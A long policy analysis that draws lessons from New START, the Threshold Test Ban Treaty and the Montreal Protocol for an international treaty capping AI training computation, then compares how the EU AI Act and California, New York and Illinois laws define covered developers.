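Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten could be Type One inspections, which checked the weapons at missile, submarine and bomber bases, including the number of warheads on missiles. The other eight were Type Two inspections, which covered weapons that were not deployed, confirmed that anything reported as converted or destroyed had been, and checked that former sites had not gone back into use.

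In 2011 each country used all 18 of its annual inspections, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By about 2020 the two countries had completed 328 inspections. Nine years of full quotas would total 324, so they seem to have used nearly every inspection available.

START I had allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* defends the new treaty's lower number on the grounds that Russia had fewer sites by then and that a Type One inspection combined two of the older visits. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* criticizes the new treaty, arguing that only two of START I's verification provisions survived largely intact. New START dropped the suspect-site inspection. Its inspectors could visit only declared and formerly declared facilities, so the treaty had nothing like the Chemical Weapons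 Convention's challenge inspection.

A quota protects the inspected side from harassment and lets the other side request an inspection without accusing it of cheating. Both help explain why Americans and Russians inspected each other hundreds of times under New START, while no country has ever used the challenge inspection procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The MIRI draft sets a quota on challenge inspections too.

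Inspectors could also confirm that an object on a missile was not nuclear without studying the design of the real warheads. A missile might carry decoys or ballast, which did not count towards the limit, and inspectors could check these with a radiation detector. The Chemical Weapons Convention's restricted sample test similarly lets inspectors check one fact without learning others.

### Satellites and the commission

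Each country relied on its national technical means, meaning its own satellites and other sensors, to monitor anything outside the declared sites. Article X prohibited interference with them, so neither side could blind or jam the other's satellites. It also banned concealment that would impede verification, with exceptions for shelters that protect weapons from the weather and for normal cover at missile bases.

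A non-interference clause would be easy to include in a compute treaty but would achieve less than it did in New START. Satellites can detect a large data centre by its buildings, power supply and cooling equipment, but they cannot detect what its chips are computing. They could also miss a cluster of a few dozen chips, which could fit in an ordinary office. Drafters would probably want to extend the clause to monitoring devices inside data centres, so that tampering with a device would be a breach even if nobody could prove an illegal training run.

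Either government could raise a complaint in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had no neutral chair or casting vote and so could settle a dispute only if both sides agreed. If one side deployed a new kind of weapon and the other thought the treaty covered it, the deploying side had to try to resolve the question in the commission but could keep the weapon in service meanwhile. In AI, the same rule would let a developer finish a disputed training run while diplomats argued. A compute treaty would need to pause disputed runs automatically, and to limit how long a pause could last so that rivals couldn't use complaints to keep delaying each other.

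The commission could also change the treaty's protocol, a long annex of definitions and procedures, as long as the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Any other change required an amendment, which had to be ratified the same way as the treaty itself.

### What happened to the treaty

New START had a ten-year term, which the parties could extend by up to five years. They extended it on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed. The extension did not require another vote in the US Senate, which made it much easier to complete at the last minute. The treaty did not provide for any extension beyond those five years.

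The two sides had already halted inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally barred American inspectors, complaining that its own inspectors did not have equal access. It then called off a meeting of the commission planned for that November, the Arms Control Association reported. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation. President Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, and Russian notifications stopped by March.

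The treaty had a withdrawal clause similar to the Chemical Weapons Convention's, with three months' notice, but no clause on suspension. When Russia suspended its participation, it therefore remained a party while withholding the inspections and data it owed the United States. The United States called the suspension "irresponsible and unlawful", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, but had no court or inspectorate to appeal to.

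American knowledge of the Russian arsenal became less precise. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* reports that, for 2024, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limits, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. Satellites can rule out a major breach because silos and submarines are large enough to see. If a party to a compute treaty lost its inspectors, it would know much less about its rival. Remote monitoring devices would at least have kept working through a pandemic. If a party deliberately refused inspections, the treaty could require it to shut down the site until inspectors return.

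The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not take up the offer. His administration wanted a new agreement that included China, whose arsenal had grown to more than 600 warheads. China refused to take part, and it has less reason to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

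Nothing has replaced New START, so the two largest nuclear arsenals have no legal cap for the first time in more than half a century. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their declaration contained no limits, and no formal negotiations had begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

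The war in Ukraine had stopped most of the treaty working three years before its end date, but the end date let the remaining limits expire without either government acting. If the treaty had been indefinite, one government would have had to announce that it was leaving. Finke points out that a fixed term would create a further problem for an AI treaty, because developers who expected it to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand.

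The United States lost interest in renewing limits with Russia partly because China, which was outside the treaty, was catching up. A compute treaty between the United States and China could fail in the same way if a third state kept buying chips.

### The test ban that waited sixteen years

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. American negotiators had expected a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Measuring a test's yield was much harder than choosing the limit, and the treaty did not take effect until December 1990.

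The original plan was to measure the size of Soviet nuclear tests with seismometers outside the Soviet Union. A seismometer records how much the ground shakes, and scientists need a formula to convert that into kilotons. American scientists had based their formula largely on tests in Nevada, where hot, geologically young rock absorbs much of the energy. The old, cold rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it better, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an identical American one unless the scientists corrected for the difference.

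Even with corrections, the US government put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield lay between half and twice the estimate. A test estimated at 200 kilotons could have had a true yield anywhere from 100 to 400, so it might have been legal. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Yet when scientists applied the same methods to American tests, about as many of those appeared to exceed the limit.

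Successive administrations decided they could not verify the cap with confidence, and the Senate withheld its consent, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990). Both governments had said in 1976 that they would observe the cap anyway.

New protocols in June 1990 resolved the dispute by letting each side measure the other's larger tests on site. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened gave the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. A reading of 200 kilotons now meant a true yield of roughly 154 to 260, clearly over the limit. The method had already worked in joint experiments, in which each country measured a test at the other's site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation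 says the success of these experiments led to ratification.

The protocols also set trigger levels well below the 150-kiloton cap. If one side planned a test above 35 kilotons, the other could inspect the site, and if the test was above 50, it could measure the yield there. A cheat therefore had to make an illegal explosion look like one of about 35 kilotons instead of 150. The Senate committee estimated that an underground cavity large enough to muffle the shock of a 300-kiloton test would take years to dig and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The MIRI draft could make cheating harder in a similar way, because it requires supervision of training runs above 10²² operations, a hundredth of its cap.

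The committee accepted that the Soviets could test slightly above 150 kilotons without the United States being certain of it, but its experts could think of no good reason for them to do so. According to the Nuclear Museum, the two sides had also agreed that one or two accidental breaches a year would not count as violations, though the other party could investigate them. Without this allowance, a test designed for 145 kilotons that came out slightly over 150 could have caused a diplomatic crisis.

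A cap on training computation needs a similar margin. If the parties accept an error of 30%, as the European Commission does, an estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations cannot prove that a developer broke a limit of 10²⁴. The treaty could instead put the burden on developers by requiring them to plan for no more than about 7 × 10²³ operations, so that an honest error would still leave them under the cap. Developers would lose some of their allowance but would have little excuse for going over.

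The measuring method also has to work on the other side's equipment. Estimates based on experience with NVIDIA chips could be wrong for Chinese chips, which may reach a different fraction of their peak speed, just as a formula for estimating the size of nuclear tests in Nevada was wrong for tests in Kazakhstan. Before agreeing on a cap, each government could run training jobs of known size on its own chips while the other's inspectors tried to estimate them. If the estimates were off by a factor of two, the negotiators would know to improve the instruments or widen the margin before asking any legislature to ratify the cap.

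## How the Montreal Protocol changes its limits

New START kept the same ceilings for fifteen years, but a cap on training computation would probably have to change, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known example of a treaty whose limits have changed as the science did. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, and scientists had warned since the early 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage it.

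The treaty at first froze developed countries' use of CFCs at its 1986 level, with cuts of 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998, according to the original text in *Article 2*, from the UN Environment Programme's Ozone Secretariat. Later decisions lowered the limit to zero in 1996. Mostafa Tolba, a former UN environment chief who helped create the treaty, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here* (2026). Countries have now phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty bans.

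### Weighted tonnes and H100-equivalents

The Protocol limits how much of the controlled substances each country produces and consumes in a year. The Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019), an unofficial text that includes changes up to 2018, defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so nobody has to measure leaks from individual refrigerators.

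Some of these chemicals do far more damage than others. The Protocol therefore gives each one an ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a kilogram does compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. A country multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by that number and adds up the results within each group of chemicals. If it makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 (potential 1.0) and 100 tonnes of CFC-115 (0.6), its total is 160 weighted tonnes. To reduce the total by a fifth, it can cut 32 tonnes of CFC-11 or about 53 tonnes of CFC-115, whichever costs less. Cutting halon-1301, a firefighting gas with a potential of 10, would not reduce this total because halon-1301 belongs to a different group.

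H100-equivalents similarly convert different chips to a common unit. The conversion is less reliable than the chemical one because it uses only a chip's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, while a chip's usefulness for training also depends on its memory and its connections to other chips. A manufacturer could design a chip that was slow in 16-bit arithmetic but fast in the lower-precision formats that developers use.

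The weights would therefore need revising, and the Protocol allows for that. In 1995 the parties lowered the ozone-depleting potential of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The change should have made no difference to the tonnes a country could produce. Methyl bromide is the only chemical in its group and its limit is a percentage of the 1991 level, so the new weight reduced a country's calculated production and its limit by the same proportion. Under a compute treaty with a fixed threshold, a new weight could change who has to declare their chips. An owner of 14 chips rated at 1.1 H100s each has 15.4 H100-equivalents, below the MIRI draft's threshold of 16. If the treaty body raised the rating to 1.2, the owner would have 16.8 and would need to declare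 the chips.

New chips need a rating from the day they go on sale. When scientists can only give a range for a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, the Protocol uses the top of the range. It is less careful with global warming potential, where a listed chemical without a value counts as zero until the parties agree on one. If an AI treaty used the same default for chips, every new model would be exempt until the treaty body had met.

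Annual limits also suit chemicals better than chips. When production of a CFC stops, the remaining stock gradually leaks away or gets destroyed, but chips keep working for years. A treaty that limited only new production would not restrict the roughly 20 million frontier chips already in use.

### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can change the Protocol by adjustment or amendment. An adjustment changes the schedule or the weight for a chemical already on the list. An amendment adds a chemical or a new kind of duty. The rules for amendments come from the treaty's parent agreement, the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 2019).

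| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the meeting | Six months | Six months |
| Vote, if efforts at consensus fail | Two-thirds of parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest | Two-thirds of parties voting |
| Who is bound | Every party | Only parties that accept it |
| When it takes effect | Six months after the UN circulates the decision, unless the decision sets another date | Ninety days after two-thirds of parties accept it, unless the amendment sets another rule |

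Changes made through the Chemical Weapons Convention's fast route for its annexes also bind every party without ratification, but an adjustment to the Protocol can go further and shut down an industry. In September 2007 the parties used an adjustment to speed up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). Industry had adopted these gases to replace CFCs because they do much less harm to the ozone layer (HCFC-22 has an ozone-depleting potential of 0.055).

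The parties must base any adjustment on the work of expert panels, which they convene at least every four years. Three panels reported to the 2007 meeting in Montreal, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007). The scientific panel named HCFC-22 as one of the main remaining causes of ozone loss, and the panel on environmental effects described the harm to health and ecosystems. The technology and economics panel recommended a faster phase-out, though it had not worked out which alternatives were cost-effective. The panels could only advise, and governments disagreed. Kuwait called a faster phase-out unrealistic, while the European Community said alternatives existed for most uses.

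Much of the bargaining was over the baseline, the level of use from which developing countries would measure their cuts. Their use was growing, so a later baseline would give them a higher limit. The United States suggested 2008–2009, and many developing countries wanted 2009–2010 or later. The delegates settled on the average of 2009 and 2010, in return for deeper cuts. The deal moved the main phase-out from 2030 to 2020 for developed countries and from 2040 to 2030 for developing ones, with small allowances for servicing old equipment.

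Setting a baseline in a future year gives everyone a reason to produce more before then. If a compute treaty set each country's chip ceiling as a share of its holdings two years later, countries would race to buy chips in the meantime. The original Protocol used 1986 as its baseline, which had already ended when the treaty was signed.

The UN circulated the 2007 decision on 14 November, according to the United Nations' *Proposition de corrections d'ajustements au protocole susmentionné* (2009), so the six months ended in mid-May 2008. The parties adopted an earlier adjustment on 7 December 1995, and it took effect for its main lists on 5 August 1996, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). In both cases, about eight months passed before the decision became binding. With the six months' notice required before the meeting, the process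 takes at least fourteen months.

The Montreal Protocol changed its limits quickly enough for ozone. Finke points out that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI progress is fast and exponential. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After fourteen months, the same cap would allow the equivalent of 3.6 times as much training, and after the four years between panel reports, 81 times as much. A compute treaty would need a much faster vote and a standing panel that reported every few months. The MIRI draft provides for 30-day emergency changes.

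Adjustments can also loosen a limit. The current text lets developed countries use small amounts of HCFCs until 2030 in making rocket engines and in sprays for treating burns. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the 2007 deal mentions only servicing, so the parties probably added these uses in their 2018 adjustment. If a compute treaty copied the adjustment rule, a majority could raise the cap even if a government objected that the higher level was unsafe. Its drafters could guard against this by requiring a larger majority to raise the cap than to lower it.

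### The Kigali Amendment

Many users of CFCs and HCFCs turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. HFCs were not on the Protocol's list, so the parties needed an amendment to control them. They adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. Under the amendment, parties measure HFCs by their warming effect relative to carbon dioxide rather than by ozone damage.

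Governments agreed that the Kigali Amendment would take effect on 1 January 2019 if at least 20 parties had ratified it. Sweden and Trinidad and Tobago brought the total above 20 on 17 November 2017, according to the SDG Knowledge Hub's *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming*. When the amendment took effect, it bound only the countries that had ratified it. Malta ratified in December 2025 and became bound on 19 March 2026, more than nine years after the Kigali meeting, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. By September 2026, 174 of the Protocol's 198 parties had accepted the amendment, according to VnEconomy's *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc* (2026). Iran is among the parties that have not accepted it.

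Countries were just as slow to join earlier amendments. Eight years after its adoption in 1999, the Beijing Amendment bound 132 of the 191 parties. Some proposals for new controls are never adopted. At the 2007 meeting, the European Union proposed action on n-propyl bromide and other short-lived chemicals. The United States replied that they posed no significant threat, and the EU dropped the proposal.

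The drafters of a compute treaty should therefore define the controlled activity broadly at the start. If the treaty covered only a model's initial training, developers might later find they could get the same gains by having the finished model practise tasks at great length. Closing that gap could take an amendment, which some countries might never ratify.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

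The Protocol puts pressure on countries that stay out, which could lose their suppliers and some of their customers. Parties had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They then drew up a list of products that contained the chemicals, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers, and were to stop importing most of these from non-parties too. Parties are also meant to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals.

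The trade rules also give countries a reason to accept amendments, because a country that refuses one may lose access to the market for the chemicals it covers. For any chemical, a "State not party" includes a party to the Protocol that has not accepted the controls on that chemical. From 2004, for example, parties had to ban trade in HCFCs with any country that had not accepted the HCFC limits, even if it had accepted everything else.

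A compute treaty could apply the same rule to chips and to the machines that make them. A ban on AI services from countries outside the treaty would be harder to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell how much computation went into the model that produced an answer. The Protocol's drafters faced a similar problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing them, and told the parties to study whether banning such goods was feasible.

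The Protocol lets parties trade with a non-party if it reports its data and they find that it fully complies with the limits. A similar exception in an AI treaty could be useful for Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. A trade ban would be less effective against a rival with its own chip industry, and it might lead that rival to expand its factories.

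### Later deadlines for developing countries

A developing country that used less than 0.3 kg of the original chemicals per person could delay its cuts by ten years. A developing country of a billion people could therefore use almost 300,000 tonnes and still qualify for the delay. A per-person allowance of AI chips would give China about four times as many as the United States, so the US government would be unlikely to accept one.

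Developed countries also pay for the transition through the Multilateral Fund, which covers the agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's technology panel estimated the need for the next three years at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. If the money or technology does not arrive, a developing country can notify the treaty's secretariat that it cannot comply, and the other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the case.

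Ten more years of CFC use in poorer countries added a limited amount of damage. Giving those countries a ten-year delay on a training cap would be far more dangerous, because companies could move their largest training runs to a country with a later deadline. A compute treaty could still give poorer countries more time to set up registries and inspections, and compensate them with money or access to AI services, as long as the cap applied everywhere from the first day.

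### How far the comparison holds

The Protocol had an advantage that a compute treaty would lack, because chemical companies could replace CFCs and keep serving the same customers. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold. A fixed schedule also gave the companies the confidence to invest in alternatives. A cap on AI computation, by contrast, is meant to prevent the product that customers want, a more capable model. The nearest equivalent to a substitute is an algorithm that achieves the same ability with less computation, which would defeat the purpose of the treaty. Companies could still sell existing models and build specialised ones below the cap, but many would regard that as a poor replacement.

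Governments fought for exemptions where substitutes were weak. Developed countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide in 2005, except for "critical" uses with no feasible alternative. The parties could not agree on those exemptions at their regular meetings and had to hold two extraordinary ones, in 2004 and 2005. In 2007 they allowed the United States up to 3,962 tonnes for 2009, less whatever it had in stock. A similar exemption in a compute treaty would permit a training run above the cap, and a developer could always argue that its next model was critical for medicine or defence.

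The Montreal Protocol also faced less pressure to reverse its cuts than an AI computation treaty would, because a factory that has switched to another chemical has little reason to switch back. A data centre under a training cap keeps its chips, so its owner could profit from a higher limit for as long as the treaty lasts.

Outsiders can check the emissions that countries report under the Protocol by sampling the air. Scientists have found a gap between reported emissions of HFC-23 and the amount measured in the atmosphere, and governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 heard calls for better monitoring. Outsiders could not check an AI treaty this way, because a secret training run leaves no such trace in the air.

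Concentrated production would help an AI treaty, as it helped the Montreal Protocol. A fairly small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could control supply at the factory. Production of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated.

### Whether rivals would accept being outvoted

Under the Protocol's voting rule, the other parties could impose an adjustment on the United States or China. Both countries accepted that rule, but the 2007 decision was not a hard test of it, because neither held out against the change. The United States had proposed a faster phase-out, and China warned of the economic cost but then committed to the targets.

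Either country would have much more to lose from a cut in an AI limit, and under the Protocol's withdrawal rules it could not escape the cut quickly. After four years of membership, a party can withdraw on one year's notice without giving a reason. An adjustment takes effect six months after the UN circulates it, so a country that gave notice on the day of circulation would still have to obey the new limit for six months. No country has ever left the ozone agreements, according to Finke, who recommends four months' notice for an AI treaty. With that notice period and the Protocol's six-month delay, an outvoted country could leave before the cut applied to it. That would make the rule easier to accept, but it would also let countries threaten to withdraw whenever a vote was close.

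Weighted voting would not solve the problem. The 1987 text required a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, and that majority had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled substances. If a compute treaty applied the same rule to chips, and the United States had 60% of them and China 15%, nothing could pass without American consent, but the other parties could outvote China. If both countries had a veto instead, neither could be outvoted, but either could block a cut that the panel considered urgent.

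The original Protocol also had a rule that might suit two rivals better. Its 50% cut in CFCs would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided to stop it. A compute treaty could halve the cap every year unless both the United States and China agreed to hold it. The cap would fall from 10²⁴ operations to 1.25 × 10²³ in three years, and neither government would have been outvoted, because both would have accepted the schedule when they ratified the treaty. But the cuts might continue after they had stopped being useful. Either government could then demand concessions for agreeing to stop them, and the other might prefer to leave the treaty.

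## How the EU AI Act and US state laws decide which developers are covered

A treaty's cap on training computation binds companies only through domestic law, which has to define the companies it covers. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have already written such definitions. Their laws require AI developers to assess risks, publish documents and report serious incidents, and none forbids a training run because of its size. A government carrying out a compute treaty would probably start from one of these definitions, but some gaps that do little harm in a disclosure law would let developers escape a ban.

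### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. A provider is any person, company or public body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider may charge for the model or give it away, and may be based anywhere in the world, though a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

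The Act loosely defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10²³ because developers typically use about that much to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data (about 17 trillion tokens, if training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens). The threshold is only indicative. A model below it still qualifies if it is unusually versatile. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP solely to transcribe speech does not qualify, because it performs only one task.

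The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider has stricter duties to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run starts, but 100,000 H100s at 50% utilisation could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two days, before notice was due. A treaty ban would therefore have to require notice before the run began.

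A provider can contest the presumption, but it must supply the evidence and keep complying while the Commission decides. That rule would suit a compute treaty better than the New START rule, which let a disputed weapon stay in service. The Commission also does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, because a model with good safeguards still has risks that somebody must manage.

The Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models of the day, so the standard rises as the field advances. The developer of a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could argue that the model was far behind the leaders. A rising standard is reasonable in a law that tries to spare smaller competitors, but it would be a mistake in a treaty, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after better models appear.

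The Commission can use a delegated act to change the 10²⁵ threshold or add other measures, such as benchmarks. A delegated act is a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects, normally within three months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. This power could cover a dangerous model that needed little computation, but the United States and China would be unlikely to give an international body the same discretion.

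### California, New York and Illinois

The three American states use the same two tests. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Counting integer operations prevents a developer from lowering its total by moving some of its arithmetic into integer formats.

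Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about each model it releases, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. A large one must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

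The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both copy these definitions almost word for word. New York's governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. As of December 2026, however, only the EU and Californian laws are in force.

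| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test | General-purpose model on the EU market, normally above 10²³ FLOP | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California |
| Test for heavier duties | Presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | Same as California | Same as California |
| Express exclusions | Exclusively military, defence or national security uses | None for particular bodies, but the law yields to conflicting federal contracts | Government bodies, academic research at New York universities, a state research consortium | Government bodies |
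| Regular review of the definitions | Commission can change the threshold itself | Yearly advice to the legislature, from January 2027 | Yearly recommendations, from 2028 | Yearly recommendations, from 2029 |
| Start date | August 2025 for general-purpose models | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with risk frameworks and audits from 2028 |

The maximum penalty for failing to publish a required document or report an incident is $1 million in California. In the other two states, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In all three, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A company with little revenue is therefore legally required to report a dangerous incident but faces no such fine if it fails to do so.

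New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The payment rule would be useful in a treaty because unpaid contributions have caused trouble for the chemical weapons inspectorate. The penalty is too small to be useful. Illinois charges $1,000 for each day without a filing, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer.

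### Computation, money and chips as tests

A fixed threshold for training computation becomes too loose as algorithms improve. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that it can also cover more companies as chips get cheaper, so a law meant for a few leading developers may come to apply to many others. Covering too many companies with a disclosure law mostly adds to business costs, but for a treaty, missing a dangerous model is the worse error.

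Somebody therefore has to keep revising the number. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the value of SB 53 depends on whether California updates it. An earlier version of the bill let the state's Attorney General change by regulation which developers were covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed that power to meet opponents' objections. They replaced it with an annual report, which can only make recommendations to the legislature. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

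California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its report, how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it, how complicated the test is, and whether people outside the company can verify the answer. These criteria would be a good checklist for treaty drafters. A test based on training computation lets developers tell early whether they are covered, but outsiders have difficulty verifying the result because the developer holds the logs.

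Revenue is easier to verify because companies have accountants and tax returns. It is also known on the first day of the year. But it measures whether a company can afford to comply, which has little to do with whether its model is dangerous. It also lags, so a developer whose revenue rises from $50 million to $2 billion in a year does not become "large" until the following January.

New York's law originally covered developers whose spending on computation exceeded $5 million for a single frontier model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). If an H100 rents for $2 per hour and runs at 50% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $112 million. A start-up with no customers that did one such run would have met both thresholds, but under the revenue test that replaced them, it has only the lighter duties.

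None of the four laws covers a company because it owns chips or rents them out. SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer buying enough computation to train a covered model. A treaty could also cover owners based on how many chips they hold, which is how the MIRI draft determines which clusters owners must declare.

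### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for moving away from model-based tests in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They proposed that the law identify large AI developers by a feature of the company, such as spending around $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and then regulate the whole company.

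They argue in part that training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Developers increasingly improve their models through reinforcement learning and by letting them reason for longer when they answer, and this longer reasoning adds nothing to the training total. A threshold that regulators set for one generation of models may therefore fail to cover the next.

They also argue that many of the risks come from the company as a whole rather than any one model. Poor security may let a spy steal the company's algorithms. The company may also use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, or run several models together that seem harmless when tested separately. Rules about a single model's release do not cover these risks. Governments already regulate banks at both levels, supervising the institution as well as its individual loans.

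A law that covered everything a developer did would also close gaps such as the European Commission's exemption for "parent" models, because the developer would gain nothing by moving work into an exempt category.

The main objection is that a small company can do something dangerous, and it gets stronger as the compute limit gets lower. With the same assumptions about rent and utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's cap, costs about $1.1 million. Thousands of companies and some individuals could afford that. A law that covered only developers spending $1 billion a year would let almost all of them exceed the cap legally.

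Defenders can reply that the paper is about the frontier, where leading developers do spend billions, and that a small company is unlikely to be the first to reach a dangerous new capability. That is a fair answer for a transparency law, but it fails for a treaty that would stop the leaders, because everyone else would have time to catch up and a small developer might well be the next to reach a dangerous capability.

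Spending is also easy to relabel. A company could classify a researcher's salary as product support, or buy computation through a supplier. American and Chinese firms follow different accounting rules, so negotiators would have to agree on a definition of research spending before they could compare firms across the two countries. Training computation is hard to measure, but it means the same thing in both countries.

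The American state laws already mix the two approaches, using computation to determine whether a developer is covered and revenue to determine how much it must do. A treaty could similarly ban oversized training runs by any person, however poor, but require resident monitors, annual audits and channels for whistleblowers only at companies above a certain size.

### Five bodies and four laws

The table applies the tests to five invented bodies:

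- A large laboratory earns $10 billion a year and sells a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.
- A start-up has raised $3 billion from investors, earns $20 million a year and sells a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.
- A cloud provider earns $80 billion a year and rents out 500,000 H100s, but trains nothing.
- A university in New York State has 200 H100s and publishes a language model trained with 2 × 10²³ operations.
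- A defence ministry trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in its own data centre, for its own analysts.

| Body | EU AI Act | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Yes, with systemic-risk duties | Yes, as a large frontier developer | Yes, as a large frontier developer |
| Start-up | Yes, with systemic-risk duties | Lighter duties only | Lighter duties only |
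| Cloud provider | No | No | No |
| University | Possibly | No | No |
| Defence ministry | No | Almost certainly not | No |

The start-up avoids the heavier American duties because the states test its revenue, not the $3 billion it has in the bank. The EU has no revenue test, so it treats the start-up like the large laboratory. If the start-up used its model only for internal research, it would generally fall outside the EU's rules, which apply to models on the market, but it would still be a frontier developer under the US state laws, which apply once training starts. A treaty meant to stop certain models from existing has to cover developers from the start of training, as the state laws do.

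Cloud providers are not covered because all four laws apply to whoever develops the model. Yet the provider may be the only party outside the laboratory that knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, which are half of the inputs to the hardware formula for estimating a training run's computation. A compute treaty that put no duties on cloud providers would lose its best independent source of evidence.

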